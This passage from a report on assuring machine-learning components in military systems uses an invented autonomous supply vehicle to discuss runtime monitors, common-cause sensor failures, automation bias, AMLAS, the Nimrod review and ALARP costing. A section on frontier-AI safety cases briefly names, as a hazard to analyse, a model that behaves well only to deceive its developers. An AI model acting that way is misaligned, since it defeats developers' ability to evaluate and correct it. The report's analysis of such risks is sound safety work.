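When nothing can check the detector's answer directly, a monitor can try to recognise images on which the answer is likely to be wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts such monitors by what they look for. Some check whether the system is inside its ODD, for example by measuring the light. "Out-of-distribution" monitors check whether an image resembles the training data. Others examine the network's internal values or outputs for signs that this particular network is about to fail.

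An image's unfamiliarity is at best a rough guide to whether a network will fail on it. Dario and colleagues explain that a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. A monitor might classify an image of a soldier in a sand-coloured smock as familiar because nearly all of it shows an ordinary track, even though the detector misses the soldier.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested a detector on 2,693 civilian photographs containing people. It found 64.3% of the people when it processed every photograph. They then added monitors, set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, that rejected photographs in which the detector had probably missed someone. With three standard monitors for unfamiliar inputs, the detector found between 65.1% and 65.5% of the people in the remaining photographs, an improvement of only 0.8 to 1.2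 percentage points.

Zimmermann and colleagues' own monitor learned from examples of the detector's failures. It compares the detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose vision model and treats disagreement as a warning. With this monitor, the detector missed 15.5% of the people in accepted photographs, down from 35.7%.

That 57% reduction would not necessarily carry over to a supply vehicle. Their detector missed more than a third of the people, which gave the monitor thousands of failures to learn from. A detector that misses 1 person in 10,000 would provide very few. The advantage was also much smaller in photographs with rain, snow or fog, where the detector found 71.4% of people with the new monitor and 67% to 68% with the standard ones. (The average over six kinds of altered image was only 34.2%, but five of the six were things like cartoons and tattoos, which matter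 little to an army.)

False alarms could also make the vehicle unusable. If its camera takes ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% means one false alarm every two seconds on average. The vehicle could wait for several warnings in a row before it stops, but waiting leaves less distance for braking. A safety case should therefore state what share of the detector's misses the monitor catches and how often the monitor stops the vehicle unnecessarily.

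Monitors can also detect more gradual changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) covers detecting shifts in the data as a whole, and suggests that they could prompt retraining and a revised safety case. A monitor that recorded clothing colours might reveal the spread of sand-coloured smocks within weeks, even if it never flagged an image in time to brake.

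### What the second sensor is worth

The army could instead add a second sensor to the vehicle to detect people. The hypothetical sensor in the earlier ALARP calculation removed 90% of the detector's misses, assuming that it misses 1 person in 10, independently of the detector. The vehicle then fails to detect someone only when both miss, which happens in 1 in 100,000 encounters (1/10,000 × 1/10).

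Now suppose that a fifth of the detector's misses have a cause that also blinds the sensor, such as thick fog. This is a common-cause failure. If *p* is the detector's miss rate, *c* is the share of its misses with a common cause and *q* is the sensor's miss rate in the remaining cases, the joint miss rate is

*p* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*] = 1/10,000 × [0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1] = 2.8 in 100,000

The sensor now removes 72% of the misses instead of 90%, and the expected number of deaths over ten years is 0.28 instead of 0.1. It would still pass the ALARP test with a disproportion factor of 3, because the ratio of cost to benefit only rises from 1.7 to 2.1. But a better sensor wouldn't help much, as these invented cases show:

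| Safeguard | Joint miss rate | Misses removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor that fails independently | 1 in 100,000 | 90% |
| Same sensor, with a fifth of the detector's misses due to fog | 2.8 in 100,000 | 72% |
| Sensor that is perfect except in fog | 2 in 100,000 | 80% |
| Original sensor, plus a visibility meter that halts the vehicle in 9 of 10 such fog cases | 1 in 100,000 | 90% |

A cheap visibility meter therefore does more than a perfect thermal camera, because it deals with the shared cause.

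The share *c* is very hard to measure. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that two systems fail independently, although testers can gain modest confidence in their independence and look for evidence against it. Some scenes are hard to interpret, and every sensor may fail on them together. Demonstrating a joint miss rate of 2.8 in 100,000 directly would take about 107,000 encounters without a joint miss, which is more than the fleet will have in its ten years of service.

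Testers could instead provoke misses by the detector and count how often the sensor misses too. That takes far fewer runs, but the result depends on how they provoke the misses. In this example, the sensor would miss 55% of the time if fog caused half of the detector's misses, but only 10% of the time if the testers never tried fog. They would need to know what share of the detector's misses fog causes in service to get the correct figure of 28%.

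The benefit also depends on how the vehicle combines its sensors. If it brakes when either sensor detects a person, the figures above apply. If it brakes only when both do, perhaps to avoid false alarms, it fails to brake for anyone whom either sensor misses. The miss rate would then be about 1 in 10, roughly a thousand times the rate with the detector alone.

Real systems can fail in less obvious ways. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across its path. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its sensors then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, so the software never established where she was heading.

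### The loss of Tornado ZG710

Analysts can treat a human operator like a second sensor and ask how often the operator fails when the machine does. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had a trained crew who decided to fire. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, explains why the crew did not stop the error.

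The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the crew's display showed it coming straight at them. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The crew interrogated the aircraft's identification system, which should have automatically identified it as friendly, but got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, in compliance with their rules of engagement.

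The battery's crew had hardly any information that could have contradicted the computer's classification. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit might not have displayed this fault to the aircrew. A working encrypted reply would have prevented the classification and the launch. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and its crew could not see the wider air picture.

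Training made matters worse because it taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But they believed a missile was coming towards them, so waiting must have seemed more dangerous than firing.

In the sensor calculation's terms, *c* was close to 1 in that minute. The missing reply misled the computer and also removed the crew's main means of checking it. A safety case could truthfully have stated that a person approved every launch, but that approval did very little to reduce this risk.

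### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. People may follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task in which accurate gauges showed every problem. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of the critical events. Students with an aid that failed to flag those events responded correctly to only 59%. A team that measured operators working alone would therefore expect them to overlook 3% of the events the machine missed, but they would overlook 41%.

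The effect of an aid's mistakes can also depend on the type of aid. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people match weapons to targets with automated help. When a generally reliable aid made a mistake, accuracy fell more if the aid recommended a decision than if it only organised the information. Less reliable aids of both kinds reduced accuracy. Rovira and colleagues advise designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to let users inspect the raw data.

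*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft-identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge tended to over-rely on it. This over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The result suggests that a short introductory course could make operators worse at supervision. However, the study did not assign knowledge at random, so something else about the people with a little knowledge may explain the result.

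None of these experiments used trained crews in real danger, so an army shouldn't copy their percentages into a safety case. But the results are a good reason for an army to measure how its own operators perform with its own equipment.

### When an operator reduces risk, and how to test it

The Ministry of Defence bases its AI policy on "meaningful human control", exercised through human involvement that suits the context. To count that involvement as a safety measure, a team has to show that the operator can act on the machine's errors. For a remote operator who watches the supply vehicle's camera feed, that requires several things, all of which testers can measure:

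| Condition | What the operator needs | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough warning to stop the vehicle before it reaches the person | Delay from the detector's miss to full braking, including the radio link |
| Information | A view that does not depend on the detector | Share of misses caught with the detector's boxes shown and hidden |
| Authority | Permission to stop without asking anyone | Response when the image is ambiguous and the delivery is urgent |
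| Workload | Few enough vehicles to watch properly | Share of misses caught with one, three and five vehicles |
| Practice | Regular experience of the detector being wrong | Share of misses caught after weeks without an error |

Delay alone can remove much of the benefit of a human operator. If the operator needs two seconds to react and the radio link adds half a second, a vehicle moving at 20 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres before it starts to brake. The operator can't help anyone who steps out closer than that. Workload also limits the benefit. Without an alarm, an operator who divides their attention equally between five screens could catch only about 20% of brief misses, because they would be looking at the right screen only that often.

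Testers have to stage misses to test this, because the invented fleet has only about one natural miss a year. They could, for example, remove the detector's box from around a volunteer on the operator's screen. If operators catch 70 of 100 independent staged misses, the true share they would catch is probably between 60% and 79%. The 100 misses should be spread across many operators, since testers would learn little about the others by testing one person 100 times.

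Operators who know that a test is under way will also watch more closely. Testers can reduce this effect by hiding a few staged misses in ordinary shifts. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff check. An army could continue these checks in service to find out whether its operators' vigilance declines.

### When stopping is dangerous

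Many civil safety arguments rely on the machine stopping as the final safeguard. Even in civil use, stopping can move the danger to someone else, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents in San Francisco in which driverless taxis interfered with emergency responders. Aircraft can't stop in the air. A supply vehicle can, but the danger of extra halts under fire could outweigh the second sensor's benefit, as the discussion of ALARP noted.

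With the common-cause failures above, the sensor averts 0.072 deaths a year. Suppose it also causes unnecessary halts near the enemy, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting an escort killed (another invented figure). About 720 such halts a year, or two a day across the fleet, would cancel the whole benefit, and an over-sensitive monitor could easily cause more.

One way to reduce the number of halts is to try a milder response before the emergency stop. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this arrangement in nuclear power stations, where a limitation system keeps the plant running within safe bounds and a separate system shuts it down only if the first fails. When the supply vehicle's sensors disagree, it could first slow to walking pace and sound its horn, then brake fully only if the laser scanner found something in its way, although slowing down would make it easier to hit.

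The best fallback may depend on where the vehicle is. In the depot it should stop at the slightest doubt, but on a road under fire it may be safer for everyone if it keeps moving slowly. The vehicle's sensors can't reliably distinguish these situations, so a commander might have to choose the fallback before each journey. Engineers would then have to verify both fallbacks, and testers would have to check how often commanders choose the wrong one.

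## How is a safety case made for a learned component, and where does the method strain?

By now the army in the invented example has evidence about its supply vehicle from counts of misses, proofs about the braking software, and tests of back-up sensors and operators. The User, who signs for the remaining risk, has to judge whether the combined evidence is enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning from the evidence to that judgement.

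Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing adopted them after their own disasters. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, explain that the regulator sets goals and the developer works out how to meet them. This suits fast-changing technology, because detailed rules would soon be out of date. Critics point out that nobody has robust evidence of how well safety cases work as a form of regulation, and Habli and colleagues accept that organisations adopt them mainly because the idea looks sound.

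### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the detector misses no more than 1 person in 10,000". Evidence is a fact, such as the log of a trial. The argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of safety-case templates for Dstl, build arguments from five kinds of step:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example one for daylight and one for dusk.
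- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing, for example the production vehicle with the prototype.
- Concretion gives a vague term a precise meaning, for example "in time" as "at least 12 metres away".
- Calculation or proof works out a value, for example a miss rate from a number of clean encounters.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a document that directly supports it.

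Each step also needs a side claim to justify it. The substitution above is sound only if the prototype and the production vehicle have the same camera at the same height and match in everything else that affects detection. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their diagrams to save space, but warn that a real safety case must include them.

They also ask reviewers to look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. Some defeaters suggest the claim is false. For example, ten misses in 10,000 encounters would be strong evidence against the claimed miss rate. Others only remove support for the claim. If every volunteer in the trial turned out to have stood upright, the detector might still be good enough, but the trial would no longer show it.

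### The top of the supply vehicle's case

The templates start from the claim that the system is "acceptably safe", a phrase Bloomfield and colleagues tie to UK defence policy. It means that the system meets its safety requirements well enough for the duty holder to sign off, which typically includes showing that the risk is tolerable and ALARP. To support that claim, the team has to show that the requirements are right, that the system meets them when it enters service, and that it will keep meeting them.

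One of their two use cases is very close to the supply vehicle: an autonomous vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass, but not over marsh or minefields. The top of the invented vehicle's case might look like this:

| Claim | Support | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover every way the vehicle could hurt someone | Hazard analysis, reviewed by soldiers who work near the vehicles | Nobody considered soldiers sleeping under a parked vehicle |
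| The detector misses no more than 1 person in 10,000 | 30,000 independent encounters without a miss | The volunteers never knelt |
| The vehicle stops in time when the detector reports someone | Proof about the braking software, plus brake tests | The proof assumed dry gravel |
| No further safety measure is reasonably practicable | Costs and benefits of a second sensor, fences and lower speeds | The team never costed a lower speed limit |
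| These claims will stay true in service | Monitoring, and a plan for software updates | Nobody has the job of reading the monitoring data |

The fourth row is an addition to the templates, which include ALARP in the meaning of "acceptably safe". A separate claim is safer here because the vehicle could meet every written requirement even if the army ignored a sensor that it should buy.

The templates assume little tension between safety and operational needs, which is wrong for a vehicle whose escorts may come under fire whenever it halts. Bloomfield and colleagues also left the role of human operators to future work, so the army would have to write its own arguments about that role and about the conflict between safety and operational needs. Reviewers at their workshops, including ministry staff and foreign specialists, received the templates well, but as of 2021 the templates had not yet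 been applied to a specific vehicle.

Two other British documents are useful at this stage. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) is a short introduction. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network, lists what a team should demonstrate about the computation, the autonomous system's architecture and the whole platform. A team could use the list to check its safety case for missing claims, but would still have to find the evidence for them.

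### The AMLAS method

The claim about the detector is the hardest one to support. The University of York developed a method for such claims, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out six stages, each with required documents and an argument pattern in which the team fills in the blanks:

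| Stage | What the team does for the detector |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out what the vehicle's safety requires of the detector |
| 2. Requirements | Turns this into targets that it can measure on a neural network |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the images |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate networks and chooses one |
| 5. Verification | Tests the chosen network independently, on images its developers have not used |
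| 6. Deployment | Installs the network in the vehicle and tests it there |

The team goes back to an earlier stage whenever a later one reveals a problem. AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly components trained on labelled examples before they enter service. It also takes the vehicle's safety requirements as given, so if the hazard analysis left out a danger, such as soldiers sleeping under parked vehicles, even a flawless AMLAS case would not address it.

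### Requirements, and the break in traceability

At stage 1, the team considers the whole vehicle. A second sensor or a remote operator may reduce what the detector has to achieve, although shared causes of failure limit how much credit the team can claim for them. At stage 2, the team has to express the result in terms of images and boxes, and a conventional safety argument fails at this step.

As the first section explained, engineers can often trace a requirement only part of the way into a learned component. The Ministry of Defence says the trace breaks at the low-level requirements, which state how the software will meet the high-level ones. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, adds that the lack of a specification makes hazard analysis very difficult, because an analyst can't easily list deviations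 from behaviour that nobody has specified.

The proposed repair is to replace the missing low-level requirements with requirements for performance, robustness and data. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, a peer-reviewed account of AMLAS, illustrate it with a driverless car that must stop at stop signs. They set three safety requirements for the car's detector:

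- It must detect a stop sign in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- It must report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

They then turn all three into a single target for the neural network, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A car could meet these figures and still be dangerous. If a tester pools the frames from all the signs, a detector that misses each sign in 1 frame out of 20 would pass, and so would one that never detects 1 sign out of 20. The car would probably still stop every time with the first detector, but with the second it would drive straight through the junctions where the sign was missed.

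A detector could also meet the network's mAP target while failing the 95% safety requirement that the target is supposed to represent. If it found the signs in only 92% of frames but never raised a false alarm, it could score 0.92.

To catch such errors, AMLAS requires the team to support a separate claim, usually through expert review or simulation, that the network's requirements are a valid version of the safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues likewise say that anyone who chooses the 0.90 threshold must show that it satisfies all three safety requirements. The repair therefore makes the team's argument complete again, but the argument now depends on reviewers' judgement where engineers used to trace requirements to the code.

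The evidence for this repair is mostly demonstrations. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for a pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking, which makes it the closest published example to the supply vehicle's case. The project showed that a team can produce the 34 pieces of safety evidence AMLAS calls for. But the system ran only in a simulator, under deliberately simple operating conditions, so there is no accident record to compare with its safety case.

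### Data and training that a supplier won't reveal

At stage 3, the team must show that its data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The Ministry of Defence uses the same four properties in its AI directive, which credits them to a 2021 paper co-written by two of the York researchers. For the supply vehicle, the images should come from a camera at the right height, cover the expected clothing, postures and lighting, have correctly drawn boxes, and include enough rare cases such as kneeling soldiers.

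Label accuracy can substantially affect a model's error rate. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which specialists labelled the images first by majority vote and then by discussing their disagreements. The same model made 30% fewer errors when the researchers switched to the labels agreed through discussion. A supply-vehicle detector could likewise appear to improve or get worse because someone redrew the boxes, even if its weights stayed the same.

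Paterson and colleagues also show how a safety case can record compromises. In their example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove those with irrelevant signs. The camera that took the images differs from the one on the car, so the team argues that the two perform comparably. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. A reviewer can challenge each decision because the documents contain the reasons for it.

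At stage 4, the developers keep a log of how they trained and chose the network. In the same example, they save time by starting from a network that someone else trained for a driverless lorry. Many real developers also start from someone else's network, and they may know little about the images it was trained on.

A supplier may also know these things and refuse to share them. The army could not then support the claims that the training data was sufficient and the development process appropriate. It could still test the detector on its own images, but it would need more of them. In the earlier calculation, lowering the assessor's initial confidence from 90% to 50% raised the number of clean encounters required from about 8,300 to about 33,000.

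The simplest fix is to secure access in the contract. If the supplier has legitimate secrets, an independent assessor could examine the data and logs under a confidentiality agreement and report any defeaters to the army. The ministry also requires risk owners to satisfy themselves, before reusing an existing model, that they have appropriate access to information about its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. This gives a User grounds to reject an undocumented detector. However, the ministry does not define "appropriate", so a User under pressure to field the vehicle could settle for a short summary.

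### How carefully should developers train a network?

Since testing alone can't demonstrate extremely low failure rates, safety standards also require more care where a failure would do more harm. DO-178C, the main standard for civil aircraft software, has five levels. A developer must meet 71 objectives at the highest level and 26 at the second lowest. IEC 61508, the electronics standard, has four "safety integrity levels".

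Nobody has settled what the equivalent would be for training a neural network. A stricter level might call for two independent teams to label the images, more varied data or several training runs. All are sensible, but there is little evidence of how much each would reduce the number of people a detector misses. AMLAS has no such levels. Its users adjust the effort through the safety requirements they bring to it, and Habli and colleagues expect more detailed arguments and evidence for more critical or novel systems.

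Standards bodies made some progress in 2024 with ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles. The technical report sorts AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can deal with them. It can help a team recognise that a detector needs extra evidence, but it doesn't specify how much. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning comes closer to a set of levels, because it relaxes some objectives for less critical uses.

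The aviation industry is also developing a standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, calls ED-324. The two organizations began work on it together in 2019, and it was still a draft in 2025. A supplier can learn from a draft but can't claim certification against it, so if a supplier cites ARP6983, the army should ask which version it used and whether the committees had approved it.

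### Verification, and what coverage measures miss

At stage 5, testers need to know whether they have tested enough. For conventional software, a common measure is the share of the code that the tests have run. If a program contains an instruction to ignore the camera in fog and no test has triggered it, the tests could have missed a fault in it. At DO-178C's highest level, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

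These measures provide very little evidence about a neural network, because the software performs almost the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every image. A single photograph of an empty track might run nearly every line of the code, so the team could report close to 100% coverage without having tested the detector on an image of a person.

Researchers have proposed counting the network's units instead. "Neuron coverage" is the share of units that at least one test has switched on. But two tests can together switch on every unit while leaving almost every combination of units untried. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues found that test sets with higher neuron coverage revealed fewer defects and contained images that were less natural. The Ministry of Defence includes structural coverage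 of the model among the measures a team could use to show that it has tested enough, but the 2020 findings suggest that a User should give a high neuron coverage figure little weight.

Covering the operating conditions is more useful. Paterson and colleagues list six features that could affect their sign detector, such as rain, glare and damage to the sign, with three or four levels of each. That makes 1,728 combinations, before removing any that can't occur. A simulator could easily produce an image of each one. But showing with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1 sign in 100 in each combination would take about 300 trials of each without a miss, or more than 500,000 in total. That target is 100 times less strict than the supply vehicle's 1 in 10,000. Coverage of conditions can therefore reveal gaps in a test, but a team can rarely run enough trials to measure the miss rate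 precisely for every combination.

The York team also wants the verification images to contain a higher proportion of realistic cases likely to cause problems than normal service does. The supply-vehicle team would then have to reweight the misses, or draw a separate random sample, to estimate the miss rate in service.

Difficult images can also help to set operating limits. Paterson and colleagues describe adding increasingly thick artificial fog to the images until the detector's performance falls below its target. If it fails only in fog thicker than the vehicle will meet, the team has an argument that the detector is robust enough. If it fails in thinner fog, the army can narrow the operational design domain (ODD). Both conclusions depend on the artificial fog resembling real fog.

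Stage 6 covers what nobody can test on the network alone. For example, how long the detector takes to find a person depends on the vehicle's processor, so the team must test the installed system before claiming that the vehicle will brake in time.

### How confident can anyone be in the whole argument?

Suppose the army is 95% confident in each of the five claims in the supply vehicle's case. All five have to be true for the vehicle to be acceptably safe. If the doubts are independent, the army's confidence in the whole case is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If at most one claim can be false, that confidence is 75%. If all the doubts have a single cause, such as a dishonest test manager, confidence in the whole case could be as high as 95%.

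A longer case makes this much worse. With 20 claims at 95% confidence each, overall confidence could be anywhere from 0% to 95%, depending on how the doubts are related. The person who has to sign usually has no good way to measure that relationship.

Researchers have proposed many methods of calculating confidence in an argument. Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017) and found that the methods could give implausible results, and that their supporters usually offered an illustrative example instead of a controlled test. Bloomfield and colleagues call such calculation a research topic. In many cases they would instead answer the defeaters one by one until no significant doubt remained.

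*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied a related method, Assurance 2.0, to an argument that an AI model could not help with cyberattacks. It found confidence hard to quantify, though trying to do so could improve the safety case. A list of unanswered defeaters is probably more useful to a User than a figure such as 77%, which gives them no idea what to do. If the User reads that nobody tested kneeling soldiers, they can order another trial or keep the vehicle away from places where soldiers kneel.

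### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can have every required part and still be worthless. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence's project team, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the loss of the aircraft for the government. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed it, which was that fuel could reach a very hot air pipe. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The people involved had generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork instead of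 using it to find out whether the aircraft was safe.

The Nimrod had no learned components, so the weakness predates AI. A team could easily make the same mistake with the supply vehicle's detector, perhaps because an ally has used it for two years or because it does well on a public benchmark. Templates might make this more likely. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, the team fills a blank in the argument with the title of a system report. This is a proper use of the pattern, but a reader of the finished diagram alone could not tell whether the report was any good. Adelard lists writing safety cases among the possible uses of generative AI in the nuclear industry. Such a tool could save engineers time, but it could also produce a fluent argument for a system that nobody had examined closely.

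Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written where possible by the organisation operating the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for danger. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry later considered and rejected risk cases. Another remedy is a "counter case", which Bloomfield and colleagues describe as an attempt to refute the main claim. The Nimrod's safety case failed despite an independent adviser, so whoever writes the counter case would need full access to the evidence and no stake in the vehicle's approval.

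### The dispute over general-purpose models

Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have also proposed safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models. These are usually meant to show that a model is safe to release, without describing any particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that the first ones will rely on "inability" arguments, in which developers show that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. Once models are that capable, these arguments will fail, and developers will have to show that something prevents the harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates sixteen possible arguments on how soon a developer could make them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems, and gives none of them the top rating on all three.

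*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* objects that AI developers use terms such as "safety case" but have substantially changed their meaning. In traditional safety engineering, a team tests claims about a specific use against a level of risk that society has accepted. The paper argues that without such a level, AI companies decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and their use of safety terms makes the result look like compliance with defence standards. One of its two authors, Heidy Khlaaf, also helped write the 2021 templates, so she isn't rejecting safety cases for AI in general.

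Feakins and colleagues want to keep safety cases for general-purpose models but restore their engineering discipline. They mainly object that developers typically build a model first and then argue that it is safe because tests found nothing bad. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument. They also found a published example that claimed a model posed no risk of new cyberattacks and cited evidence directly, without an argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

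They propose to fix this by starting with the hazards, assessing and controlling the risks during development, and keeping the safety case up to date until the model goes out of use. The two hazards they work through are a model that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that behaves well only to deceive its developers. These examples are based on earlier theoretical sketches, so they can't show that the approach would make a real model safer.

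Habli and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of safety case by treating the argument about a general-purpose model as one part of a larger case, which also covers the system that contains the model, the people who use it and the ethical trade-offs. This fits defence practice well, because the ministry already approves systems for particular uses. But support for the proposal is narrower than it looks, since Habli co-wrote it, AMLAS and the 2026 critique.

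For an army, the critics have the better argument. The developer of the language model in the earlier example, which turns supply requests into a standard form, might have an excellent case that the model can't help anyone make a pathogen. That would be no evidence about whether the model will change a request for 400 litres of water into one for 40. The army would have to identify the hazards of its own use, and the developer's safety case would be at most one piece of evidence. A company deciding whether to release a model to the public, by contrast, can't list every use in advance. The newer arguments at least address that decision, even if they don't fully qualify as safety cases.

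## Can a risk be judged ALARP when its size is uncertain?

Most of the ALARP arithmetic so far has treated the supply vehicle's miss rate as known. Suppose instead that the army has tested the invented detector on only 3,000 people, and that it found all of them. By the earlier formula, the army can be 95% confident only that the detector misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000. If it missed 1 in 1,000, the fleet would kill one person a year, and each soldier's risk would be five times the Health and Safety Executive's limit for workers, as the discussion of assurance risk showed. At the usual miss rate of 1 in 10,000, each soldier's risk would be half the limit.

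The vehicle's risk may therefore be tolerable or intolerable, given its test record. The boundary is a miss rate of 1 in 5,000. The army would need about 15,000 encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the detector's miss rate is lower than that, and its 3,000 give only about 45% confidence.

The User has to decide whether a risk is ALARP, because under the Ministry of Defence's *Journey to ALARP* (2019) nobody may operate equipment until someone has formally assessed and justified its risks and declared them tolerable and ALARP.

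It can be easier to decide whether the army should reduce the risk further. With a disproportion factor of 3, the army must buy the £3 million second sensor if it would avert at least 0.5 deaths over ten years. The sensor would avert that many if the detector misses more than about 1 person in 18,000. The army should therefore buy it whether the true miss rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, and doesn't need another trial to find out which.

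The sensor might also make the risk tolerable. If the detector misses 1 person in 1,000 and the sensor independently catches 90% of those misses, each soldier's risk falls to 1 in 2,000. But in the earlier fog example, the sensor caught only 72% of the misses, which would leave the risk at 1.4 in 1,000, still above the limit.

### Putting a price on uncertainty

One response is to include the uncertainty in the cost calculation. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this for a neural network that inspects welds. Three of its five authors list HSE among their affiliations, but the paper is research, not HSE guidance.

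They define model risk as the expected cost of acting on a model's outputs. For a model with a fixed list of outputs, it is

model risk = Σ Pr(*s*) × Pr(*o* | *s*) × cost(*o*, *s*)

Here *s* is the true state of the weld, *o* is the model's output, and the sum covers every combination of the two. Pr(*o* | *s*) is the probability of that output when the weld is in that state. If nobody acts on the model's output, the only model risk is the cost of developing the model, however unreliable it is.

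The network sorts X-ray images, called radiographs, into four classes. A weld may be sound, cracked, porous (with gas pockets in the metal) or lacking penetration, which means that the weld metal hasn't filled the joint. Di Francesco and colleagues tested it on 246 radiographs:

| True state | Radiographs tested | Classified correctly | Defect called sound | Wrong defect reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
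| Sound | 77 | 72 | Not applicable | 5 (4 as porosity, 1 as cracking) |
| Cracking | 64 | 62 | 2 | None |
| Porosity | 45 | 37 | 7 | 1 (as lack of penetration) |
| Lack of penetration | 60 | All 60 | None | None |

They then assigned costs. An inspector costs £350 per radiograph. A repair costs £1,000 for cracking, £500 for porosity and £3,000 for lack of penetration. If nobody repairs a weld that lacks penetration, it fails at an average cost of £97,500. Three quarters of these failures are minor, such as leaks, and cost about £50,000. The rest are major, such as ruptures, and cost £240,000 on average. A missed crack costs half as much as missed lack of penetration, and missed porosity costs a tenth as much.

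The table below compares the expected cost per radiograph of three methods. In the hybrid method, an inspector checks only the welds that the network flags for cracking or lack of penetration.

| True state | Inspector | Network alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

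The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds, and the inspector is cheapest for every kind of defect. Since no one knows which welds are defective before inspection, the best method depends on the mix of sound and defective welds. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is cheapest overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

### How an assumption decides the ranking

The last row looks wrong, because the network correctly classified all 60 welds that lacked penetration, yet relying on it supposedly costs over £1,100 more per radiograph than paying an inspector.

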